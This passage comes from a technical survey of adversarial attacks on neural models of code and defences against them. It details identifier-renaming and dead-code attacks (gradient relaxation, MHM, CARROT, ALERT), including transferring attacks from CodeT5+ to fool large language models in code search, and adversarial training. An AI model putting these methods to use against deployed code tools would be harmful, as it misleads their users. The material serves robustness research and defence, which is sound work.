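It has five sites, because the attacker can rename `b` or `r`, or insert a print statement before, between or after the two lines. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the predicted name from `foo` to `delete`. Even here, if the attacker changes two sites using a vocabulary of ten words, there are 10 pairs of sites and 100 ways to fill each pair. That makes 1,000 combinations before the attack removes any name clashes.

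For each site $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. Let $x_i$ be the one-hot vector of the present word and $u_i$ that of the new word. The model then receives

$$x'_i = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i\,u_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

Here $k$ is the number of sites that the attacker may change, and all occurrences of a variable change together. The attack must find the $z$ and $u$ that maximize the loss.

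Yes-or-no choices don't have gradients, so Srikant and colleagues temporarily allow fractions, which is called a *continuous relaxation*. For instance, a site can be 70% selected, with a new word that is 60% `world` and 40% `set`. If the old word is `b`, the network receives a blend of embeddings that is 30% `b`, 42% `world` and 28% `set`. No real program matches this blend, but the network can still process it, and the attacker can follow the gradient of the network's loss.

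A gradient step may produce values that aren't allowed, so each step ends with a *projection*, which moves them to the nearest allowed values. Suppose the attacker may change only one site, so the values can add up to at most 1, and a step leaves three sites with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8. Subtracting 0.35 from each and setting the negative result to zero gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0, which add up to 1. After the last step, the attack treats the values as probabilities and samples an actual program from them.

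Srikant and colleagues tested two ways of taking the steps. *Joint optimization* updates sites and words together. *Alternating optimization* first improves the sites with the words fixed, then the words with the sites fixed. Each round of alternating optimization takes twice as much computation, but it reached its best results in three rounds, while joint optimization needed about ten.

The loss also changes abruptly between nearby blends, so the gradient at one point may say little about the points around it. *Randomized smoothing* replaces the loss at a point with an average over slightly shifted copies. In practice the attack uses ten random shifts and applies them only to the words:

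$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L(z, u + \mu\tau)\big], \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

Here $\tau$ is a random vector of length at most 1. One of their Python examples shows the effect of smoothing on a method that the model correctly names `call`. Without smoothing, the attack renames the parameter `a` to `copies`, and the model still predicts `call`. With smoothing, it renames the same parameter to `datetime`, and the model predicts `create`.

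The next table compares the attacks on a seq2seq model for method naming. The test set is 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly, and the table gives the share of words in those names that the model got wrong after each attack. The first row is the earlier attack, which chooses words by gradient and sites at random.

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
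|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint optimization | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating optimization | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint, with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

Srikant and colleagues emphasize a 52% improvement over the earlier attack, which is their largest gain, for one site in Python. For five sites in Java, the improvement is 22%.

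The gain also comes more from smoothing than from choosing the sites. For one site in Python, alternating optimization without smoothing adds 3.3 points, and smoothing adds another 7.1. For five sites in Java, choosing the sites adds a quarter of a point and smoothing adds 7.1. But smoothing takes more computation. If each update of the words uses ten gradients and each update of the sites uses one, three rounds take 33 gradient computations, compared with one for the earlier attack. Extra iterations made no difference to the earlier attack, so running it longer wouldn't have closed the gap.

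Srikant and colleagues report that random words at random sites changed 0.00% of the output in both languages, for one site and for five. This figure is hard to believe, even though they tested only functions that the model had named perfectly, which are presumably harder to disturb. The result covers thousands of programs, and in the Java experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a random print statement alone lowered seq2seq's F1 by 2.7 points. The comparison between the two gradient attacks doesn't depend on this figure.

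The improvement doesn't depend on print statements, which preserve only a program's label. When Srikant and colleagues excluded them, the success rate of the strongest attack on Python fell from 30.25% to 26.46% with one site and barely changed with five. Changing more sites also brought diminishing returns, as going from five sites to 20 raised the attack's success rate only from about 50% to 60%.

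### Using a small model's gradients against a larger one

Most attackers can't compute gradients for a commercial language model, but they can build the attack on a small open model and hope that it transfers. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their adversarial programs transferred between models trained on the same data.

In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had much more success on a different task, code search. A code search system converts a query and each piece of code into vectors, and ranks the code by how similar its vector is to the query's. Wang and colleagues rename identifiers in an irrelevant piece of code to make it rank higher. They use the same linear score as *HotFlip*, with similarity to the query in place of the loss. They sum the gradients over all occurrences of a word instead of averaging them, which doesn't change the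 order of the candidates for a single name. They also give a bonus to words that resemble words in the query, and require new names to keep the style of the old ones, such as the capitals in `camelCase`.

They generated attacks on CodeT5+, a small model, and tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model had to find the function that matched a description, and the attack had altered two of the wrong candidates. The figures are for Python:

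| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini accuracy | Gemini-3.1-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Full attack | 81% | 79% |
| Without gradients | 87% | 88% |
| Without the bonus for query words | 89% | 87% |
| Without the style rule | 93% | 91% |

Gradients from the small model clearly help against the larger ones, but the style rule matters more. Wang and colleagues think the incoherent names from an unrestricted search are less likely to mislead large language models. That is a practical reason to restrict the allowed names, whether or not a human reviewer would notice the incoherent ones.

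These results don't show that renaming attacks transfer equally well on other tasks. Copying the query's words into a function is a natural way to fool almost any search model, but a method-naming model has no query to copy from. On Nomic-embed-code, a search model about 60 times the size of CodeT5+, the full attack raised similarity by 0.39. Without gradients the rise was 0.35, but without the bonus for query words it was only 0.23.

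Wang and colleagues also compared their method with DAMP, which they adapted to code search. DAMP had direct access to the gradients of the target model, OASIS, and raised similarity by 0.10 in 81 minutes of computing. Their own attack, transferred from CodeT5+, raised it by 0.19 in 47 minutes. The better search objective evidently mattered more than access to the target model's gradients.

### Rewrites that gradients cannot choose

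All these methods need a slot in the program where one word can replace another. Srikant and colleagues extend the idea to inserting a print statement. The statement always has the same form, so a number between 0 and 1 can represent how strongly it is present. Swapping two statements or unrolling a loop provides no such slot. For example, unrolling the loop in `contains` copies several lines, which shifts the tokens after them and changes the syntax tree. Yefet and colleagues left statement and operator swaps out of DAMP because they are not differentiable.

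Leaving out structural rewrites can make a model look safer than it is. Srikant and colleagues dropped loop unrolling and try/catch blocks, partly because they considered the effect of these transformations negligible. But in the Java experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, adding a try/catch block with a gradient-chosen name had been the most damaging single transformation for seq2seq. The attack had to add the block before it could use the gradient to choose the exception's name.

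For structural rewrites, an attacker has to produce each version of the program, run the model on it and compare the results. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) also separates structure from words but uses gradients for neither. Its attack changes the structure first, then replaces identifiers one at a time in a greedy search, using the model's output to judge each replacement.

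## Searching by sampling and queries

A search without gradients needs more runs of the model to find a good name, but it works for any rewrite a tool can make, even when the attacker can't see the weights. In such a *black-box* attack, the attacker sends the model a program and reads the answer, usually with a probability for each label. Each run is a *query*, and attackers try to use few queries because a remote service may charge for them, limit them or flag unusual activity.

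The search still has to produce working programs. Zhang and colleagues tested GeneticAttack, a method for fooling models of English text, on an LSTM that classifies C and C++ programs. It fooled the LSTM on 92.5% of the samples, but only 11.1% of the rewrites that did so were valid code. It couldn't attack the tree-based classifier because that model first parses the program into a syntax tree, which can't be done with invalid code.

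### Sampling rewrites at random

Bielik and Vechev use the simplest method that handles every kind of rewrite. For each program, their sampler draws $t$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0.1, 0.4)$, then applies a modification at each position with probability $t$. If several modifications fit a position, it picks one at random. The search can stop at the first rewrite that fools the model or after a fixed number of tries.

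Drawing a new $t$ each time varies the number of edits. In a program with 200 positions, $t = 0.05$ changes about 10 of them and $t = 0.4$ changes about 80. Roughly 40% of the draws are negative, and these presumably leave the program unchanged.

Bielik and Vechev call this a greedy search, which is confusing because a greedy search normally takes whichever next step looks best, while this sampler has no information about which positions or values matter to the model. They also describe a guided version that picks positions in proportion to the size of the gradient there, but their experiments use the unguided one.

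The success of an unguided search depends on the number of tries. Bielik and Vechev try 20 modifications per sample in each pass over the training data and 1,300 per sample when they measure robustness. Suppose one random modification in 1,000 fools the model on some program. The chance of finding one is 2% with 20 tries and 73% with 1,300. The search during training is therefore much weaker than the one at test time, although it gets new chances in every pass.

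### MHM: a random walk that favours errors

MHM, the renaming attack by Zhang and colleagues, also proposes changes at random, but it uses the model's output to decide which to keep. The name stands for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the distribution favours valid programs that the model gets wrong:

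$$\pi(x) \propto \big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, V(x)$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $y$, and $V(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a valid program and 0 otherwise.

Each step starts with a proposal. MHM picks one of the variables or functions that the program defines, picks a new name from a random set of candidates that the program doesn't already define, and renames every occurrence. All choices are equally likely, so `count` is no more likely to become `cnt` than `parser`. MHM then accepts the new program $x'$ with probability

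$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,Q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,Q(x' \mid x)}\right\} \approx \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - p_y(x')}{1 - p_y(x)}\right\}$$

where $Q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The approximation treats a renaming and its reverse as equally likely proposals, so the two $Q$ terms cancel.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and the first proposal, renaming `i` to `queue`, lowers it to 0.75. The ratio is $0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5$, and MHM always accepts a proposal with a ratio above 1. The next proposal would raise the probability to 0.95. Its ratio is $0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2$, so MHM accepts it only if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.2. MHM draws 0.6, so it rejects the proposal and keeps the program with `queue`.

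Accepting some bad steps lets the search leave a dead end, but also makes it less direct. A program whose correct label has a probability of 0 gets only twice the weight of one whose correct label has a probability of 0.5, so the search favours the worst case only weakly once the model's prediction is uncertain. MHM runs for up to a set number of steps and can collect several adversarial examples in one run.

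Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs per model. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of them for the LSTM and 92.1% for the tree-based classifier, even though the tree-based classifier was more accurate on unmodified code. One example suggests why names are such an effective target. A program about prime numbers contained the identifier `sushu`, which is romanized Chinese for "prime number", and the model's prediction changed when MHM renamed it to `maxindex`.

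### CARROT: testing many candidates and keeping the best

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) presents CARROT, which replaces the random walk with hill climbing. In each round, CARROT creates a set of rewritten programs and runs the model on all of them. If the model mislabels one, the search stops. Otherwise, CARROT picks the program for which the model assigns the correct label the lowest probability, moves to it if that probability is lower than the current program's, and starts another round. The search also stops after a fixed number of rounds.

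The renaming version picks its candidates by gradient. For replacing name $s$ with name $t$, the score is

$$S(t, s) = \frac{e_t - e_s}{\lVert e_t - e_s \rVert} \cdot g$$

where $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $s$. This differs from the linear score in *HotFlip* by the division, which removes the length of the jump. A word twice as far away in the same direction gets the same score. CARROT doesn't rely on the score alone, because it runs the model on each of the highest-scoring candidates (40 per round against the recurrent models) and so catches many of the cases where the straight-line estimate is wrong.

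A second version inserts and deletes statements that do nothing, such as `if(false);`, `while(false);` or a lone semicolon. It chooses them at random and uses the model only to compare the results. The chance of an insertion falls as the number of inserted statements grows. If the limit is five and two are already there, the chance is 3/5.

Hill climbing never accepts a worse program, so it can get stuck where MHM would not. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.90. Renaming `i` alone raises it to 0.92, renaming `target` alone raises it to 0.91, and renaming both lowers it to 0.40. CARROT rejects each renaming by itself, so it never tries both together. MHM accepts renaming `i` with probability $0.08 / 0.10$, or 80%, and can then rename `target`.

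CARROT was a more effective attack than MHM on most models and tasks, but in clone detection MHM was far more effective against two tree-based models. In the experiment logs, CARROT's renaming search often got stuck on this task.

CARROT found an adversarial example after an average of 174 model calls when renaming and 210 when editing statements, while MHM needed 457. These averages cover three models (two recurrent ones and the tree-based classifier) on three tasks. But the comparison limited MHM to 50 steps, and Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm makes one new query per step, so the tested version must have queried many candidates at each step. The average of 457 may reflect this version more than random walks in general.

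The same experiments included a plain random walk, which proposes one renaming at a time and keeps it if the probability of the correct label falls. The random walk lowered the three models' accuracy or F1 by 46% to 66% of its original value, while CARROT's renaming lowered it by 93% on average. But the random walk could make at most 100 proposals per program, and CARROT could test up to 2,000 candidates, so it is unclear how much of CARROT's advantage came from using gradients and how much from testing more candidates.

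### ALERT: a quick search, then a thorough one

ALERT, the attack from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, searches among far fewer names, chosen to fit the context. It hides each piece of a variable name and uses CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT to fill the gap, a task these models learned in their original training. It generates 60 candidates per occurrence and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the original name's. The search needs no gradients from the model under attack.

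ALERT then decides which variable to rename first. It replaces one occurrence at a time with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The importance of a variable is the sum over its occurrences:

$$\text{importance}(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{occurrences of } v} \big(p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i})\big)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the program with occurrence $i$ hidden. In the `contains` method, `i` occurs four times and `target` twice. If hiding any one `i` lowers the model's confidence by 0.04, the importance of `i` is the sum over its occurrences, 0.16. If hiding `target` lowers confidence by 0.02 in the parameter list and 0.10 in the comparison, the importance of `target` is 0.12. ALERT starts with `i`, even though hiding `target` in the comparison causes the largest single drop.

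The greedy stage tries every candidate name for the most important variable and stops if one of them fools the model. Otherwise, it keeps the name that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next variable, until no variables are left. This is fast, but it settles on a name for the first variable before trying any combination with names for the second.

A genetic algorithm runs if the greedy stage fails. It represents each possible attack as a list of renamings, such as `i` to `queue` and `target` to `goal`. The starting population has one list per variable, each containing only that variable's best renaming from the greedy stage. *Crossover* cuts two lists at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other, so a list that renames only `i` and a list that renames only `target` can produce one that renames both. *Mutation* replaces one new name with another candidate.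 The algorithm uses crossover 70% of the time and keeps the lists that lower the correct label's probability most.

Each round produces 64 new lists. The search runs for ten rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is more, so `contains` would get ten rounds and up to 640 queries. But the population has only as many lists as the program has variables, which leaves little variety to combine in a short method.

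### Success rates and query counts

Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with a version of MHM that had to choose from the same natural names. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model and task | MHM, same names | ALERT, greedy stage only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
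| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

ALERT outperforms the other attack in every row, even when it uses only its greedy stage. Both attacks chose from the same names, so ALERT's advantage comes from how it searches.

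ALERT's greedy stage alone used 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, and full ALERT used 49.62% fewer, so the genetic stage roughly triples the number of queries. It adds 14.7 points in authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT and between 1.2 and 5.5 points elsewhere. An attacker who pays per query might reasonably stop after the greedy stage, but someone testing their own model has little reason to stop there.

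The high success rates in vulnerability detection may partly reflect weak models. Both were only about 64% accurate on unmodified code, so they may often have been close to changing their answers anyway. The authorship test set contains only 132 files. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports success rates of 59.8% for CARROT and 61.5% for ALERT on this task with GraphCodeBERT, a difference of about two programs. The paper's own attack, GraphCodeAttack, reached 84.1%, a lead too large to attribute to a few files.

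Yang and colleagues argue that DAMP's gradient method doesn't carry over to CodeBERT, because DAMP replaces a name as one unit and CodeBERT splits a name like `index2dict` into several pieces. The objection to DAMP is fair, but it doesn't rule out other gradient methods for CodeBERT. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* reports that CARROT's gradient-guided renaming lowered CodeBERT's F1 by more than 90% in defect prediction.

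After ALERT, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, criticized existing attacks for having too few substitute names and for the resources needed to check each one. DIP, an attack described in *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), inserts dead code and needs no information about the model it attacks. Gao, Wang and Wang presented *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (2023) at PLDI, a programming-language research conference.

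### Shrinking the search

All of these methods search a fixed space of rewrites for harmful ones. Bielik and Vechev shrink that space by changing the model so that most rewrites can't affect a given prediction. They call this *representation refinement*.

A graph neural network passes information only along edges, so a node with no path to where the prediction is made can't influence the prediction. If only five of 200 positions have such a path, a search can ignore changes to the values at the other 195.

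The aim is to remove as many edges as possible without making the model worse:

$$\min_{\alpha \subseteq \Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} |\alpha(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,y)} L(w, \alpha(x), y) \approx \sum_{(x,y)} L(w, x, y)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of all edge kinds, $\alpha$ is the set of kinds to keep, and $|\alpha(x)|$ is the number of edges left in program $x$. The sums run over the training samples. Bielik and Vechev use the gradient to find the nodes that matter to each prediction. They then use an integer linear program to find the set of edge kinds that keeps those nodes connected to the prediction with the fewest edges. Solving it takes less than a second.

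Their example is the function that converts a colour code:

```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

To predict the type that `parseInt` returns, a model needs only the method's name and the fact that it is called with two arguments. One possible refinement keeps just those parts of the graph. Renaming `hex` to `color` then can't change the prediction or the model's confidence in it, whatever the weights are. Before refinement, the same renaming lowered the confidence from 1.0 to 0.6.

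The name `radix` is, however, useful evidence for the type of the second argument. A single refinement for both predictions would either keep a name that one doesn't need or remove a name that the other needs. Bielik and Vechev therefore train several models, each of which uses its own refinement and makes a share of the predictions.

The kind of an edge depends only on its own type and the types of the two nodes it joins, such as "identifier" or "binary expression". Names play no part in deciding which edges stay, so a renaming attack can't affect the refinement. Using only types also makes the refinement rather coarse. In an example with six nodes, the method keeps one edge that the prediction doesn't need because it is the same kind as an edge the prediction does need. Refinement protects less completely against structural rewrites, which can still add nodes and edges of the kinds that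 remain.

Refinement also works better when the model may decline to answer, because otherwise the method would have to keep most of the edges to keep the loss roughly equal. When the remaining graph is very small, it can be possible to test every valid renaming instead of a sample. The method doesn't currently work for recurrent networks, where information from any token can reach the tokens after it.

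### Matching the search to the rewrite

The table lists the rewrites each search handles and the access it needs. Most black-box attacks here use label probabilities to guide the search, which they can't do if a service returns only the predicted label.

| Search | Suitable rewrites | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP and similar gradient searches | Names and strings in fixed slots | Gradients |
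| Random sampling | Any | Final answers |
| MHM | Renaming | Label probabilities |
| CARROT, renaming | Renaming | Gradients and label probabilities |
| CARROT, statements | Inserting and deleting dead statements | Label probabilities |
| ALERT | Renaming with natural names | Label probabilities |
| DIP | Inserting dead code | None |
| Refinement with random sampling | Any, for graph models | Control over training |

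## Putting the search inside the training loop

A few seconds is acceptable for an attack on a single program, but min-max training has to attack every training program repeatedly. With ten passes over a training set of 500,000 methods, a search that takes one second per method would run for 58 days on one machine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore designed a training procedure with a much faster search. Most of its details are shortcuts that speed up the search but weaken the attack.

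### The procedure step by step

The procedure separates the steps that depend on the model's weights from those that don't. The attack picks the position of a print statement at random, so this choice can be made before training. The most harmful word for a hole depends on the weights and changes as they change.

1. **Build the sketches.** Before training, apply each of the eight transformations to every training program, and store the resulting program sketches with their holes still open.
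2. **Fill the holes.** Choose the words by taking one gradient step against the current model, and store the completed programs.
3. **Select the worst variant.** Take a *mini-batch*, the small group of programs that the model processes before each weight update. Run the current model on the batch under each transformation, and keep the transformation with the highest average loss.
4. **Update the weights.** Combine the loss on the original programs with the loss on the selected variants, and take one step of gradient descent on the weights. The words in the holes stay fixed during this step.
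5. **Refresh the fillings.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 for one or two *epochs* (full passes over the training data). Then return to step 2 and fill the same sketches with new words.

For the `contains` method, step 1 stores one sketch with a hole in place of `target`, another with a hole in a dead declaration, and so on. Suppose step 2 puts `queue` in place of `target`. The model then trains on `queue` whenever a batch with this method uses parameter renaming. At the next refresh, after the model has learned to handle `queue`, the gradient may point to `parser` instead, which would fill the same hole in the unchanged sketch.

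### What the shortcuts give up

Building a sketch means parsing a program, editing its syntax tree and printing the result as code again. Doing this once avoids repeating it in every epoch, but requires storing eight sketches per program, or four million for 500,000 methods. It also fixes the random choices throughout training. If a method has ten local variables, its renaming sketch covers one of them, and the other nine always keep their names. The model still learns from renaming different kinds of variables, because the choice varies between methods.

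Another shortcut is to train with $k = 1$, applying only one transformation at a time. Sequences of two would need 64 sketches per program, and sequences of five would need 32,768. But rewrites that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a model chooses between two names and the correct one leads by a score of 2.0. Renaming a parameter cuts the lead by 1.2, and adding dead code cuts it by 1.3. Either rewrite alone leaves the correct name ahead, with a loss of about 0.4. If the effects add up, both together put the wrong name ahead by 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.97.

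Training on single rewrites can still help here. If it halves the effect of each rewrite, the two together cut the lead by only 1.25 and the model stays correct. This works when the effects of different rewrites roughly add up, but it doesn't protect against a combination whose effect is much larger than the sum of the individual effects.

Refreshing the words only periodically also saves computation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose new words once per epoch for seq2seq and once every two epochs for code2seq. With 500,000 methods and batches of 256, an epoch has nearly 2,000 weight updates, so the last batch before a refresh contains words chosen for a model about 2,000 updates old, or 4,000 with the longer interval. Step 3 partly makes up for this by using the current model to choose among the stored variants. But these contain only eight old fillings, and the word that would now do the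 most harm may not be in any of them.

### The composite loss on a batch of two programs

Step 4 minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\lambda\, L(w, x, y) + (1 - \lambda)\, \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)$$

The first term is the *clean loss*, on the original program, and the second is the *adversarial loss*. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each term gets. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.4$ by grid search, training with several values and keeping the one that gave the best results.

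The formula picks the worst rewrite for each program, while step 3 picks one transformation for the whole batch. A batch of two programs is enough to show the difference. Suppose the model has these losses:

| | Renaming | Dead code | Try/catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Program B | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

An attacker who can choose separately for each program uses dead code on A and renaming on B, for an average loss of $(1.4 + 1.6)/2 = 1.5$. An attacker who must use the same transformation on both chooses renaming, for an average of 1.25. If the average clean loss is 0.6, the composite losses are

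$$0.4 \cdot 0.6 + 0.6 \cdot 1.5 = 1.14 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \cdot 0.6 + 0.6 \cdot 1.25 = 0.99$$

The bigger problem is that the batch rule trains the model on program A with a renamed variable, the mildest of A's three rewrites. The model therefore learns nothing from the dead code, the rewrite that most hurts its performance on A.

Larger batches make this worse in one respect. If half of a large training set behaves like A and half like B, almost every batch has average losses close to 1.25 for renaming, 1.05 for dead code and 1.20 for try/catch. The batch rule therefore picks renaming almost every time until training has pushed the loss under renaming below 1.20, and then it starts picking try/catch. It picks dead code last, even though dead code is the worst case for half of the programs. The batch rule doesn't save any runs of the model, since both rules need the loss of every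 program under every transformation. It is presumably more convenient, because the training code can prepare eight versions of a batch and pick one instead of assembling a new batch from pieces.

In principle, the clean term shouldn't be necessary. If the attacker may also leave the program unchanged, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, so making the worst-case loss low would make the clean loss low too. Bielik and Vechev's objective includes only the worst modification of each program, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. But a model with limited capacity may never reach a low loss on the worst rewrites, in which case $\lambda$ determines which programs it gets right.

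With $\lambda$ near 0, the model trains almost entirely on rewritten programs full of misleading words found by gradient search. It gets little training on the code that people actually write, and it may learn to give too little weight to names that are good evidence in ordinary programs. With $\lambda$ near 1, the adversarial loss hardly affects the weights. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a clean loss of 0.6 contributes 0.57 to the total and an adversarial loss of 1.5 contributes only 0.075, so most of the computation used to find the rewrites is wasted.

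The balance also shifts during training even if $\lambda$ stays the same. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose the clean loss has fallen to 0.05 ($p$ is about 0.95), while the adversarial loss is still 1.5 ($p$ is about 0.22). With $\lambda = 0.4$, the weighted gradient from the rewritten program is then about 24 times as large as the one from the original. A value that looks balanced can therefore produce mostly adversarial training by the end. The 0.4 also comes from particular models, data and attacks, and there is little reason to expect it to suit others. Yefet and colleagues, for example, add the clean and adversarial losses with equal weight, which amounts to $\lambda = 0.5$.

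### Why training on the worst rewrite works

When the weights change, the worst rewrite may change too. It might seem that the update should take this into account and anticipate the attacker's next choice. *Danskin's theorem*, a result from 1967, makes this unnecessary: to find how the worst-case loss responds to a small change in the weights, it is enough to find the worst input, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient there. In symbols, if $q^*$ is the single worst rewrite of $x$, then

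$$\nabla_w \max_{q \in Q(x)} L(w, q(x), y) = \nabla_w L(w, q^*(x), y)$$

For example, suppose the model has one weight $w$, the attacker chooses one number $\delta$, and the loss is $5 + w\delta - \delta^2/2$. The attacker maximizes the loss by choosing $\delta = w$, so the worst-case loss is $5 + w^2/2$. At $w = 3$, this is 9.5 and its slope is 3. The shortcut of holding $\delta$ at 3 and differentiating the original loss with respect to $w$ gives the same slope, since that derivative is $\delta$. The attacker's reaction to a change in $w$ can be ignored because $\delta = 3$ already maximizes the loss, so a small change in $\delta$ has no first-order effect on it.

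This justifies step 4, where the words in the holes stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues use the theorem in the same way for images. The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, and their image networks don't quite satisfy this because they contain units with a kink, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input. Mądry and colleagues argue that the conclusion still holds in practice, and their experiments support this. LSTMs come closer to meeting the requirement because their standard units are smooth.

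The more serious gap is that the theorem needs the true maximum. In the toy problem, a search that stops at $\delta = 2$ finds a loss of 9 and a slope of 2. The slope has the right sign but understates how strongly the worst-case loss depends on the weight. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which studies image models, notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but that adversarial training still gives good robustness in experiments, at least against the kind of change used in training.

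Mądry and colleagues point out that if an incomplete search finds the worst input within some smaller set, the gradient there is the right one for an attacker confined to that set. Each shortcut that Ramakrishnan and colleagues take shrinks the set. Training with $k = 1$ limits the attacker to single transformations, fixed sketches limit it to one place per transformation, and the batch rule makes it use the same transformation on every program in a batch. The training is then a sound way to resist that weaker attacker, but only experiments can show whether it also protects against a stronger one.

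### What changes when the rewrites are discrete

The lack of a smooth path from `array` to `ttypes` makes the search hard, but the weight update only requires the loss to be smooth in the weights, and it is, whatever the inputs are. With a limited number of transformations and a fixed vocabulary, each program has a finite set of rewrites. Suppose the worst rewrite has a loss of 1.5 and the next worst 1.4. A small enough change to the weights can't reverse their order, so near the current weights the worst-case loss equals the loss on the worst rewrite, and the two have the same gradient.

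Real updates aren't always small enough, though. Suppose a model has two weights, and two rewrites of the same program, say renaming a variable to `queue` or to `parser`, both have a loss of 1.0. Let the gradient of the loss be $(1, 2)$ for `queue` and $(1, -2)$ for `parser`, and let each update move the weights by 0.1 times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the losses change in straight lines, training proceeds like this:

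| | Loss with `queue` | Loss with `parser` | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After one update on `queue` | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second update, after a new search finds `parser` | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second update, with `queue` again | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first update increases the worst-case loss. The simple form of the theorem fails at an exact tie, and a near tie causes the same problem if the step is large enough to change which rewrite is worst. Searching again before the second update corrects this, and after two updates the model handles both names better than at the start. If the second update reuses `queue` instead, the loss on `queue` reaches zero, but the model becomes steadily easier to fool with `parser`.

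If the search for a worst-case variable name ends slightly short of the maximum loss, training may update the weights in the wrong direction, because two names can have almost equal losses and quite different gradients. This can also happen with images, but an image search that ends slightly short of the maximum often finds an image nearly identical to the worst case, with nearly the same gradient.

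Gao and colleagues address the discrete case directly. They describe their main contribution to defence as a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour, and they used this theory to design a simple version of the training. They report that it made every model they evaluated more robust, by a wider margin than the other defences did, against both the best earlier attacks and their own.

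In the same evaluation, the new attack was significantly more effective than earlier ones on both defended and undefended models, so a defence that looks strong against known attacks may look weaker against a better search. A theory of the weight update can't remove this problem, because even if it justifies fitting the model to the worst rewrite, a search still has to find that rewrite.

### What goes wrong when the search is weak

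The loss on any rewrite the search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the true worst rewrite of a program has a loss of 3.0 and the search finds one with a loss of 1.2. Training lowers the loss on the found rewrite to 0.4, and the reported adversarial loss falls with it. The loss on the missed rewrite may also have fallen, if the model learned something general about names, or it may still be 3.0, and the training log would look the same either way.

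If the search is so weak that the rewrites it finds are barely worse than the originals, the composite loss almost equals the clean loss, and the procedure amounts to data augmentation with extra computation. Training can also lower the adversarial loss by making the search fail. With a single gradient step per hole, this can happen if the gradient at the placeholder points towards harmless words, even though harmful ones remain.

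A stronger search seems to help. Srikant and colleagues report that training with their attack produces more robust models than training with the earlier one. We would expect this if the missed rewrites matter, but a model also has an advantage when tested against the attack it was trained with, so the test has to include other attacks.

### How often to search again

Old examples cause trouble because they were found against an earlier version of the model. In the `queue` and `parser` example, a single update made the first search out of date. Real updates are much smaller relative to the loss, and each averages over many programs, so a filling probably stays useful for more than one update. We can't know in advance how many, and the number probably changes during training. Fillings go stale soonest early on, when the weights move fastest. If training starts from random weights, the first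 fillings are also close to random choices, because an untrained model's gradients carry little information about which names will later mislead it.

The best evidence on the harm from stale examples comes from models of English text. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compared *offline augmentation*, which attacks a trained model and then retrains it once on the results, with *online augmentation*, which generates new adversarial examples at every training step. Like program transformations, its attacks made discrete changes that preserved the label, so the setting is closer to code than images are.

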